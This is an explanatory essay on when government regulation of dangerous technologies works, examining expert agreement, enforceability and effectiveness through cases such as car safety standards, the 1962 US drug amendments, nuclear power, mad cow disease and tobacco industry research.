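# When regulation of a dangerous technology works: expert agreement, evidence and enforcement

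## The claim and its three conditions

Governments regulate dangerous technologies by making and enforcing rules about how people may build, sell and use them. They regulate steam boilers, medicines, cars, pesticides and nuclear reactors this way. A familiar argument is that such regulation works only under three conditions: experts broadly agree on the risk, they broadly agree on the remedy, and the rule takes effect in practice. On this view, governments should hold back from regulating if any condition is missing. People have made versions of this argument in disputes over chemicals, genetic engineering and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

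### What a regulator does

A regulator is usually a public agency that a legislature has put in charge of one kind of danger. It sets rules, such as a maximum pressure for a boiler. It can also require a licence to sell or operate the technology. It inspects, and it punishes violations with fines, closures or court action. Lodge (2009), in *The Public Management of Risk*, groups this work into setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour, and argues that control of a risk needs all three at once. A strict standard achieves little if the agency has no inspectors, or if they can only send warning letters.

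Rules like these apply before anyone gets hurt. Liability applies afterwards, when an injured person sues and a court that finds the maker responsible orders it to pay. The National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986) describes how Americans who once hesitated to sue a steamship company over a boiler explosion came to sue readily, helped by class actions (which join many people's claims in one suit) and by lawyers who take a share of the winnings instead of a fee. Such suits can change what a company does without any new law. In 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, a feature that told users' friends what they had bought on other websites. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, recounts that almost 70,000 people signed a petition against it and users brought class actions. Facebook eventually closed the feature and paid $9.5 million into a fund for online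 privacy.

Liability does not require an agency to foresee the harm. But the victim has to show what caused it, money cannot undo a death, and a firm cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the firm is worth.

Few technologies start with no law at all, because courts and older statutes already apply to them. Kreps treats nuclear weapons as the exception. No existing law fitted them, so the US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Genetic engineering already came under at least five government agencies when the National Academy of Engineering's book appeared. To "hold back" therefore means to add no new rule while the existing rules and the courts still apply.

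### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A government regulates a technology's danger well only if there is agreement on the risk: most relevant experts accept that the technology causes, or is likely to cause, a given harm of roughly a given size.
2. It regulates well only if there is agreement on the remedy: most relevant experts accept that a given measure would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.
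3. It regulates well only if the rule takes effect in practice.
4. A government that cannot regulate a danger well should not add a rule against it.
5. So where any of the conditions in 1 to 3 is missing, the government should hold back.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about how the world works, which we can test against history, but premise 4 is a claim about what governments ought to do, and it is easy to overlook. A clumsy rule may still prevent more harm than no rule. Lodge points out that regulators can err in two directions, by restricting something harmless or by letting something harmful through. A government that holds back makes fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second, and whether that is better depends on how bad each error would be in the particular case.

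### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

A condition for successful regulation can be necessary, sufficient or merely helpful. Regulation fails without a necessary condition and succeeds whenever a sufficient one holds. A helpful condition improves the odds, but a government may still succeed without it. The words "only if" in the claim mean that its conditions are necessary. In ordinary debate, people confuse these three kinds of condition. For example, someone who says that the government must act because the science is clear is treating agreement on the risk as sufficient.

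Experts can agree on an enforceable remedy while disagreeing about the risk. In an invented case, a company sells a sealant that stops window frames from rotting. Of every ten toxicologists, three think its fumes put 500 children a year in hospital, and seven think the fumes are harmless. All of them accept that a primer would trap nine-tenths of the fumes, and they consider €2 million a year nationwide a low price for that precaution. Inspectors could enforce a rule requiring the primer, because they can check in any shop whether it comes with the tin.

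An adviser who considers agreement on the risk necessary tells the government to wait and pay for more studies. One who considers agreement on the remedy sufficient tells it to require the primer now, and would say the same if only one toxicologist in a hundred were worried. An adviser who considers each condition helpful estimates the cost of each hospital admission prevented. If the split among toxicologists means a 30 percent chance that the fumes are harmful, the rule prevents on average 0.3 × 500 × 0.9 = 135 admissions a year, at about €15,000 each. That looks worth paying. If the only remedy were a ban costing €400 million a year, it would prevent on average 0.3 × 500 = 150 admissions a year at about €2.7 million each, and waiting would look wise. Turning a head count of experts into a probability is crude, but it lets this adviser decide by the price of the remedy and the size of the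 harm, which the adviser who insists on agreement never considers.

The readings also require different evidence. One clear success without agreement on the risk would refute the claim that such agreement is necessary, and one clear failure with all three conditions in place would refute the claim that they are jointly sufficient. Neither case would refute the weaker claim that the conditions help, which is about odds and can only be tested by comparing many cases.

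### A condition that risks being circular

From here on, "takes effect" in premise 3 means that **compliance can be observed and violations punished**. A legislator can check this before voting by asking what an inspector would have to see and what the penalty would be. If "takes effect" meant "is effective", the premise would be untestable. A rule's effectiveness is the reduction in harm that it causes, compared with what would have happened without it, so the premise would amount to saying that regulation reduces harm only if it reduces harm. That is true by definition, and it wouldn't help a legislator decide how to vote, because whether a rule has reduced harm is known only years later.

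People can comply with a safety law without the law making them safer. Britain's seat-belt law, which took effect in January 1983, was easy to enforce because police can see a belt from the roadside, and the share of people wearing one rose from about 36 percent to 95 percent. Whether the law saved lives is disputed. Adams (2016), in the chapter *Risk and Culture*, argues that belted drivers felt safer and drove less carefully, so that road deaths did not fall and more of the danger shifted to pedestrians and cyclists. The transport department and two road-safety bodies credited the law with saving 60,000 lives over 25 years. Adams calls that preposterous, since it comes to 2,400 a year, more than the number of car occupants who died annually before the law. Most road-safety researchers do credit belts with saving lives, and an inflated official figure does not show that the law saved none.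 Both sides agree that most people complied, so the compliance rate cannot settle whether the law was effective.

### Why the argument is plausible

An agency always has more hazards than inspectors, and unless experts roughly agree on how large each danger is, it has no good way to decide which to tackle first. Firms can also challenge its rules in court, where judges ask for the evidence behind them, and a divided profession can supply expert witnesses to both sides. The same division hurts an injured person who sues, so relying on liability instead of regulation does not avoid the problem. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks, observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions, political merits tend to count for more than technical ones. Adams similarly says that policymakers feel free to act on their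 beliefs or prejudices about risks on which scientists "don't know or cannot agree".

Without agreement on the remedy, a government may order something useless, or never learn whether what it ordered was useful. *Science Policy For Multilateral Environmental Governance* (Haas, 2002) gives the example of the North Sea. In the 1980s the governments around it agreed to cut their emissions of many contaminants by 30 to 50 percent, without usable knowledge of how those substances moved through the water and where they settled. Britain stopped dumping sewage sludge there even though the evidence suggested that its share of the problem was marginal. Haas writes that the environmental effects of the cuts are unknown. The cuts may well have done some good.

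Haas concludes that science is necessary for good policy but not for cooperation, because governments can agree on a rule, and even carry it out, with little or no scientific knowledge. The environmental treaties that reduced damage all had some arrangement for supplying "usable knowledge", meaning accurate information that politicians can act on. This comes close to the necessary reading of the argument but is a weaker claim, because a treaty can have a standing channel for scientific advice while the scientists still disagree.

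Enforcement matters because the text of a law does little to determine its effect. The Central African Republic has speed limits, drink-drive limits, helmet laws and seat-belt laws, yet by Adams's figures it has more than 3,000 times as many road deaths per vehicle as Norway. Adams attributes such gaps more to people's attitudes than to laws or engineering. The two countries also differ in wealth and hospitals, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of policing. In rich countries, the firms being regulated may be better staffed than their regulators. The National Academy of Engineering's book mentions one leading company with a health and safety unit of 125 people at headquarters, probably more than most American state governments could assemble.

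### Experts who move governments

Political scientists have a theory of how agreement among experts turns into policy. Haas calls the experts in question an "epistemic community": a network of professionals whose competence in some field others recognise, and who can speak with authority on the policy questions in it. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act;
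- beliefs about what causes the problem;
- standards for judging what counts as valid knowledge;
- a common policy project.

In this argument, experts agree on the risk because they share beliefs about causes, and they agree on the remedy largely because they share a project.

The process starts when leaders face a problem they do not understand, often after a shock such as an accident or an alarming finding, and turn to specialists. By explaining what causes what, the specialists shape what the leaders take their country's interests to be. Some specialists then move into ministries and international secretariats, where their view becomes routine and can outlast the crisis. Contributors to Haas's journal issue traced this pattern in several fields, including the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals and the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, which American arms-control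 experts helped to bring about.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, proposes that the more cohesive an epistemic community is, the more likely it is to have a high degree of influence on policy. This fits the view that expert agreement is helpful better than the view that it is necessary. It is also a hypothesis, and Cross complains that most research in the field has looked at single cases and made few comparisons. Clark, Mitchell and Cash, in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, list consensus about a problem, its causes and its solutions as only one of several explanations for why some scientific assessments sway governments and others do not. Other explanations include public attention and the way an assessment brings scientists and officials together. They also report the sceptics' argument that governments tend to distrust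 science produced abroad because they suspect an attempt at manipulation.

Even when experts influence policy, the results can be bad, because a united profession can be wrong. Haas concedes in a footnote that shared understandings can have serious unintended consequences, and cites a study of military planners' faith in the offensive before the First World War.

### Known or unknown, agreed or contested

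The other older idea comes from *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Douglas and the political scientist Wildavsky. They sorted problems of risk by whether knowledge about the danger is certain and whether people agree on what they want. Each combination has its own kind of problem and solution. The example technologies in the table do not come from the book.

| | People agree on the aim | People contest the aim |
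|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is certain | A technical problem; the solution is calculation. Steam boilers | A problem of disagreement; the solution is coercion or more discussion. Nuclear power |
| Knowledge is uncertain | A problem of information; the solution is research. Mobile phones | A problem of both knowledge and consent; Douglas and Wildavsky put a question mark for the solution. Genetically modified crops in the 1990s |

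Engineers know why boilers burst, and everyone wants to prevent it. According to the LSE Impact Blog (2022), governments can settle such matters quickly because the evidence is agreed and there is little conflict over values. By contrast, Wildavsky's rough figures suggest that 95 percent of nuclear engineers and physicists thought nuclear power safe enough compared with the alternatives, while perhaps 60 percent of the public was very wary of it. Adams lists mobile phones among the risks that science has not settled, but people hardly dispute the aim, which is to keep their phones without falling ill from them. When farmers first planted genetically modified crops, ecologists were unsure how the new genes would spread, and the public was divided. Some people saw the crops as an answer to hunger, and others as a danger that big business was imposing on them for profit.

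The table only partly matches the argument's conditions. Its rows correspond roughly to agreement on the risk, but its columns concern what the public wants, while the argument mentions only experts. Values do enter the argument through the phrase "acceptable cost" in premise 2, because toxicologists have no special authority on what cost a society should accept. They also enter through enforcement. Lodge notes that compliance becomes more expensive to secure where people distrust authority. A rule on nuclear power could therefore have the specialists' full support and still meet problems that the three conditions, as stated, do not predict.

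Douglas and Wildavsky also drew a lesson from uncertainty that differs from premise 4. They argued that nobody can know all the risks they face, but people have to act as if they did, so the dangers a society picks out depend partly on its institutions and loyalties. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected in 1982 that their book came close to treating every danger as a product of culture, even though some pollution does make people ill.

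The objection matters to anyone using the table, because someone has to decide which row a hazard belongs in. In 2016, Adams still listed passive smoking and global warming among the risks where scientists do not know or cannot agree, although most specialists by then accepted that both were harmful. Adams also recalls that medical statisticians exposed the dangers of asbestos and smoking only after overcoming resistance from the industries that profited. If governments hold back while a danger looks uncertain, those industries have a good reason to keep it looking uncertain.

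## What makes a regulation effective

Testing the argument against history requires a way to tell which rules worked. Two people who agree on every fact about a rule can still disagree about whether it worked, if one judges it by the text of the law and the other by hospital admissions.

Political scientists who study treaties distinguish between a rule's output, outcome and impact. The output is the written rule and the staff and offices that apply it. The outcome is the change in behaviour the rule causes, and the impact is the change in the harm itself. Young warns in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* that success in output and outcome does not guarantee progress on the problem. In one set of 37 cases that Young cites, half of the arrangements changed behaviour but only 35 percent did much to solve the problem.

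Seat belts in the United States show that people may not use the safety equipment a regulation requires manufacturers to install. By the late 1960s carmakers had to fit belts, and they did, but in 1983 fewer than 15 percent of people wore them. States then began requiring people to buckle up, and by 2007 more than 80 percent did. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, estimate that safety equipment saved 4,275 lives in 1983 and 11,331 in 1988. They attribute much of the increase from the mid-1980s to people using belts that were already in their cars.

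### The comparison with no rule

Effectiveness depends on what would have happened without the rule, so a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Young gives a formula for the right one:

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

Here AP is the actual outcome, NR is the outcome there would have been with no rule, and CO is the best achievable outcome. Suppose a river carries 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant a year when the countries along it sign a treaty, and 600 tonnes a year ten years later. Factories were closing anyway, so without the treaty the figure would have been 900. The best achievable figure was 400. Then E = (600 − 900) / (400 − 900) = 0.6, so the treaty achieved 60 percent of what was possible. Someone who compared only the figures before and after would credit the treaty with removing 400 tonnes a year instead of 300.

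Nobody can observe what would have happened without a regulation, so analysts have to estimate it from earlier trends, from a similar place that had no such rule, or from knowledge of how a device works. The disputes over regulating cars, medicines and nuclear power are largely about this estimate.

### Safer cars and riskier drivers

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Peltzman argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that drivers had responded by taking more risks. He reasoned that drivers trade safety against other things they want, such as arriving sooner. Adams later made a similar argument about Britain's seat-belt law.

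To test this, Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and found no difference from the actual rate. People inside cars were more likely to survive a crash, but more deaths among people outside the car cancelled the gain, according to Robertson's summary of the finding in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977). Peltzman's most confident conclusion was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

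Critics challenged Peltzman's estimate of what the death rate would have been without the rules. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found that they omitted important factors and were too unstable to predict anything. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the model on richer data and found that the rules had cut deaths substantially, with little or no sign of riskier driving. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) did find some riskier driving, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it. Peltzman has since conceded a good deal, calling the study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo (Peltzman and Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*). He still holds that people offset safety rules to some degree, and says that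 his critics dispute only how much.

The largest recent estimate comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency that writes the car standards. Simons and colleagues calculate that safety equipment saved more than 860,000 lives in the US between 1968 and 2019. They credit the standards with only 552,174 of those lives, or 64 percent, because carmakers fitted some of the equipment voluntarily. The standards' share rose from 143 of the 812 lives saved in 1968 to 27,723 of 40,099 in 2019.

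These figures deserve some caution because the agency is evaluating its own work and, as the journalist Jensen reports, concedes that no database could yield an exact count. The estimate is also based on how well each device performs, which can miss extra crashes caused by riskier driving. But Peltzman's original result is now very hard to believe. About 36,000 people died on American roads in 2019. To cancel out the 27,723 lives saved, riskier driving would have had to cause about three-quarters of those deaths.

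The standards also look cheap relative to their benefits. Equipment and fuel attributable to them cost $586 billion over the 52 years, or about $1.1 million per life saved, without counting the injuries prevented. The agency values a life at $11.3 million, so the benefits exceed the costs even if it has overstated the number of lives saved fivefold.

### Medicines that never arrived

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept it off the American market in the early 1960s because a medical officer, Frances Kelsey, judged the testing inadequate. But firms could still hand out unapproved drugs for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that about 20,000 American patients received thalidomide this way, and that ten deformed babies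 were born as a result.

Congress responded with the 1962 drug amendments. Firms already had to show that a new drug was safe, and now they also had to prove that it worked, in well-controlled trials whose plans the FDA could reject. The paperwork grew as a result. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new product in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that American firms introduced an average of 41.5 drugs containing a previously unsold compound each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 law, he fitted an equation to the years up to 1962, using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation predicted 41 new drugs a year for the later period. He attributed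 the entire gap of 25 a year to the law.

Peltzman found few signs that the 25 drugs lost each year were all useless. If advertising had been fooling doctors into prescribing bad drugs, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned better, but before 1962 they mostly held up. The American Medical Association's published evaluations gave some support to the law's defenders. By Peltzman's deliberately harsh reading, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective or poor value, against 9 of 94 from 1964–70. Still, he calculated that patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs and another $50 million from weaker price competition. They saved perhaps as much as $100 million on bad drugs, but probably less than half that. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on the $5 billion they spent on medicines.

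At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied that the decline had begun before the law. It was right: the number of new drugs had fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. But Peltzman's equation accounted for that fall and predicted a recovery, which never came. The agency also said that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years. This is a better reply, because one good antibiotic matters more than many minor variants of existing drugs. Peltzman answered that the FDA's criteria for "important" were subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant shift.

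The FDA's third reply was that Americans were not missing any valuable drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this was close to a tautology, because the FDA itself decided what was known. Between 1968 and 1972 it approved no new cardiovascular drugs. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau retracted the agency's earlier statements, after the pharmacologist William Wardell had documented useful drugs sold in Britain but not in America. One of the drugs in dispute was practolol, a heart medicine that some asthma patients could tolerate better than the American alternative. Practolol, which American caution had kept out of the country, then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

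A more serious problem with the estimate is that thalidomide would have frightened drug companies and doctors even if Congress had done nothing, and an equation fitted to the years before the scandal cannot separate the effect of that fear from the effect of the law. Peltzman's comparison with Britain helps separate them, because Britain had thalidomide victims too. The US introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. So the law probably reduced the number of new drugs, though perhaps by fewer than 25 a year.

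It is much less clear whether the law did more harm than good. The 1973 paper leaves out safety, which was half the point of the law. Peltzman studied safety elsewhere and found no significant benefit, but Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative, since nobody knows how many disasters the law has prevented. In Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Hooper and Henderson say that the amendments would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide tragedy and have caused deaths for six decades. Their first claim is too hasty, because the American babies were harmed through the kind of casual testing that the law restricted.

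Slow reviews may also have caused some of the harm. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) cites research on a 1992 reform that let the FDA charge fees in return for meeting performance goals. The research found that patients gained significantly, with minimal loss of safety, while firms still had to prove that their drugs worked.

### Nuclear power and the fuels that replaced it

Nuclear safety rules are hard to judge because the accidents they are meant to prevent almost never happen. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its requirements for control rooms, training and emergency plans. No American power reactor has melted down since, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). This record alone cannot confirm that reactors meet the commission's goal of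 a 1 in 10,000 risk per reactor-year. Even if the true risk were 1 in 1,500, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of no meltdowns over that period.

Insurers and the industry also supplemented the rules with their own oversight. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and that one insurer, owned by the utilities, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that runs its own inspections. After one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the chief executive's firing. The government still deserves some of the credit, because Trout names the constant threat of government action as one reason self-regulation worked.

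The effect of regulation on building costs is just as hard to isolate. American reactors became several times more expensive between the late 1960s and the 1980s, partly because new rules forced builders to redo finished work. Eash-Gates and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), found that more than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Regulation may also have caused some of the soft costs, so these results do not fully separate its effect from other causes.

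If a rule stops a reactor from being built, people still need electricity. Markandya and Wilkinson, in *Electricity generation and health* (2007), estimated that European coal power killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, compared with about 3 for gas and fewer than 0.1 for nuclear. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, generating the same electricity from coal would kill about 200 people a year, and from gas more than 20, though plants with modern filters do less damage.

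For comparison, suppose that scrapping the safety rules raised a reactor's risk of a meltdown from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,500 a year, and that each meltdown eventually killed 10,000 people, roughly the World Health Organization's projection for Chernobyl. Scrapping the rules would then cause about six more deaths per reactor per year. A rule that prevented those deaths would still increase deaths overall if it also kept the reactor from being built and gas took its place. This calculation leaves out evacuations and ruined land, and a rule that made reactors safer without preventing their construction would save lives.

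Germany's nuclear phase-out is closer to a measured case, although it closed working reactors instead of tightening the rules on them. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated how each power plant would have run without the closures that followed the Fukushima accident. Coal and imports replaced most of the lost power, which cost society €3–8 billion a year, mainly through deaths from air pollution.

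The US is now trying to make reactors quicker to approve. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application, and to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer. The order called for proposed rules by February 2026 and final ones by November 2026. Supporters expect the changes to make reactors cheaper, while critics fear they will weaken the regulator. Reactors take years to build and accidents are rare, so it is far too early to say who is right.

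### Two errors, one easier to see

Lodge describes two errors a regulator can make: allowing a harmful technology and blocking a beneficial one. Both can kill, but harmful approvals usually get more attention. A patient injured by a drug can be identified and often hires a lawyer, while one who dies because a drug arrived five years late, or because no company developed it, looks like any other victim of the disease. Likewise, Chernobyl is widely known, but deaths from coal smoke are recorded as ordinary heart and lung disease.

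Politicians respond to what they can see. Seidman quotes an FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, who said that Congress had held too many hearings criticising drug approvals to count, but that he could not find one about a failure to approve. Officials learn from this that delay is safe for them. Companies push the other way, because they know when an agency is holding up their product. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told Congress that industry put a thousand times more pressure on the FDA than consumer groups did. So the greater visibility of bad approvals does not show that agencies block too much overall.

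Blocked technologies also become visible when the people who want them can organise. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They could do so because they knew that they were ill and that the drugs existed, whereas patients can't demand access to a drug that was never invented.

### A short test

A rule deserves to be called effective if it passes three checks:

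1. **Harm fell.** The measure should allow for how much people use the technology, such as deaths per mile driven, since total harm can rise simply because traffic does.
2. **The rule caused the fall.** This takes a believable estimate of what would have happened otherwise, including what firms would have done voluntarily. American nuclear rules are hardest to judge here.
3. **The new harms and costs were smaller than the harm prevented.** Car standards pass easily. For the 1962 drug law the answer depends on how many disasters it prevented, which nobody has managed to count.

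## What counts as agreement among experts

The argument's first two premises depend on what "most relevant experts" accept. A legislator applying them has to decide who the relevant experts are and then find out what they think, and can make a mistake at either step.

Experts can agree without being unanimous. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, doubts that any wide agreement in the history of science has been complete. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, yet doctors treat patients on the assumption that it does and universities teach it as fact. If a single dissenter were enough to rule out agreement, no technology would satisfy premise 1.

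A negotiated statement can make experts look more united than they are. Committee members may let a claim stand as the group's position even if they privately disagree with it. In 1956 leading geneticists wrote a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences. Miller recounts that it masked major disagreements about which doses were safe. The geneticists worried that physicists would claim the subject for themselves if geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

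Experts who answer a survey privately have less reason to hide their doubts, but they have not discussed the question and may interpret it differently. If 70 percent of toxicologists call a chemical "dangerous", some may mean at any dose and others only if someone drinks it. Premise 1 requires experts to agree on roughly how large the harm is, and answers to a vague question cannot show whether they do.

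### Three ways to measure it

Climate science shows how much a survey's result depends on whom it includes. In 2009 Doran and Zimmerman asked earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Only about three in ten of those invited replied, and 82 percent of them said yes. Among climatologists who mostly published on climate, 75 of 77 said yes, which is the survey's well-known 97 percent. Among economic geologists, who study deposits of minerals and fuels, the figure was 47 percent.

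Another method is to count publications. Cook and colleagues (2013) classified the abstracts of nearly 12,000 climate papers. About two-thirds took no position on whether humans were warming the planet, and 97 percent of the rest accepted that they were. Some critics counted the first group as doubtful. More likely, the researchers saw no need to restate something their field took for granted, but a count of abstracts cannot prove that. Counting publications also gives more weight to laboratories that publish often, and it misses unpublished studies that found no effect.

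Governments often prefer an assessment panel, a group of specialists who read the evidence and report on it. A panel can exclude bad studies, which a count cannot do. But whoever picks the members can influence its conclusions, and members who disagree may settle on wording vague enough for everyone to sign. The 1956 radiation report came from such a panel.

The three methods fail in different ways, so a legislator can have more confidence when they all lead to the same conclusion, as they do on the human role in climate change.

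### Experts with something to sell

The people who know a technology best are often those who build it and profit from it. When the US National Cancer Institute set out to develop a less hazardous cigarette, it invited tobacco companies onto the planning committee. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, it did so because it assumed the companies wanted safer cigarettes and because it lacked their knowledge of the product. The second reason was a good one, since the regulated firm knows much more about the danger than the regulator does, a problem called information asymmetry.

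A count of expert opinion could leave out anyone with a financial interest, but in some fields few people would remain. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite research finding that most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. They also complain that an article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors.

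A more practical approach is to require firms to hand over their measurements, and to let people without a stake interpret them. A company's chemist can say exactly what is in the smoke, but the chemist's salary may depend on whether they judge it safe enough to sell.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

The philosopher Tucker argues in *The epistemic significance of consensus* that consensus is neither necessary nor sufficient for presuming that a belief is knowledge. Miller suggests asking what best explains the agreement. Experts may agree because they know something, but they may also share a prejudice, have been lucky, or want to look united.

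Miller thinks knowledge is the most likely explanation for agreement among experts when three conditions, all matters of degree, hold together. The first is that the experts use the same standards of evidence, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. The second is that several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. The third is that the experts are socially diverse, which makes it less likely that one shared bias or interest produced the agreement.

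Freedom to dissent matters for a similar reason. If doubters lose their jobs, the experts will appear to agree whether or not the claim is true, so their agreement is weak evidence for the claim.

Expert agreement is also stronger evidence when the experts would probably have noticed if they were wrong. Suppose a new food additive is equally likely to be safe or to make people ill within weeks. If it is safe, there is a 95 percent chance that experts will agree that it is. If it is harmful, there is only a 10 percent chance that they will mistakenly agree that it is safe. Their agreement then raises the probability that it is safe from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90 percent.

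Now suppose that the illness takes twenty years to appear and the additive has been on sale for five. Even if the additive is harmful, there might be a 90 percent chance that the experts call it safe, because nobody is ill yet. Their agreement then raises the probability that it is safe from 50 percent to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent. The experts are as sincere and united as before, but their agreement is now almost no evidence that the additive is safe.

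### Mad cow disease

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in late 1986. The government asked four scientists, led by the zoologist Richard Southwood, to assess the danger. They reported in 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. They relied heavily on an analogy with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had suffered from for more than two centuries, apparently without harming the people who ate them.

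Ministers repeated the reassurance more often than the warning. According to the official BSE Inquiry, the government told people for ten years that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that ten young people had caught a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is always fatal, and that BSE was the probable source. The national surveillance unit's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (NCJDRSU, 2025) lists 178 deaths from the variant, with a peak of 28 in 2000 and the most recent in 2016.

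The official view met few of the conditions for trusting expert agreement. It relied mainly on the comparison with sheep. None of the four scientists specialised in this kind of disease, and the microbiologist Pennington noted in the London Review of Books that some Scottish scientists, Welsh public health doctors and Northern Irish vets had only a marginal role. Above all, the disease takes years to develop in people. The statement "There is no evidence that BSE can be transmitted to humans" was therefore true for years mostly because it was too early for the evidence to exist, and the good health of beef-eaters in 1989 could not show that beef was safe.

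The government did take precautions while reassuring people. In 1988 it banned feed containing the remains of cattle and sheep, which was spreading the disease among cattle, and in 1989 it banned the riskiest offal, such as brain and spinal cord, from human food. These rules probably prevented many infections, even though most official advisers thought the risk to people was remote. But in 1995, inspectors making unannounced visits found many slaughterhouses breaking the offal rules. Staff had heard for years that beef was safe, so they had little reason to be strict.

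### Tobacco

In the BSE crisis, official experts agreed too readily that beef was safe. Researchers established early that tobacco was dangerous, but the tobacco industry spent decades making them look divided.

*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and that a landmark article in a leading American medical journal confirmed the link in 1950. Such studies compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of other people. In 1953 researchers in New York showed that mice developed tumours when painted with cigarette tar. Patients can misremember how much they smoked, and mouse skin is a poor model for human lungs. But these weaknesses are unrelated, so it would have been a strange coincidence for both methods to wrongly implicate cigarettes.

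Later in the 1950s, studies that followed large groups of smokers and non-smokers for years supported the same conclusion. In 1957 a study group with members from four American cancer and heart organisations concluded that the evidence established smoking as a cause of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt". *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes how leading epidemiologists and statisticians answered the remaining critics in detail in 1959. They accepted that there was more to learn but said this was no reason to withhold judgment. Specialists had broadly agreed for years by the time Britain's Royal College of Physicians published its report on smoking in 1962 and the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, followed in 1964.

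The tobacco companies had begun their response in December 1953, when the heads of six of them met and agreed to "fight science with science", as *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) puts it. On the advice of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and questioned the others. The committee also supported good research when that was useful. For example, it backed the work of Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, because his findings gave the industry something else to blame.

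The historians Oreskes and Conway found, from company documents disclosed in lawsuits, that the tobacco industry's own research had linked smoking to disease. So the companies were helping to prolong a public dispute after their own scientists had found evidence against them.

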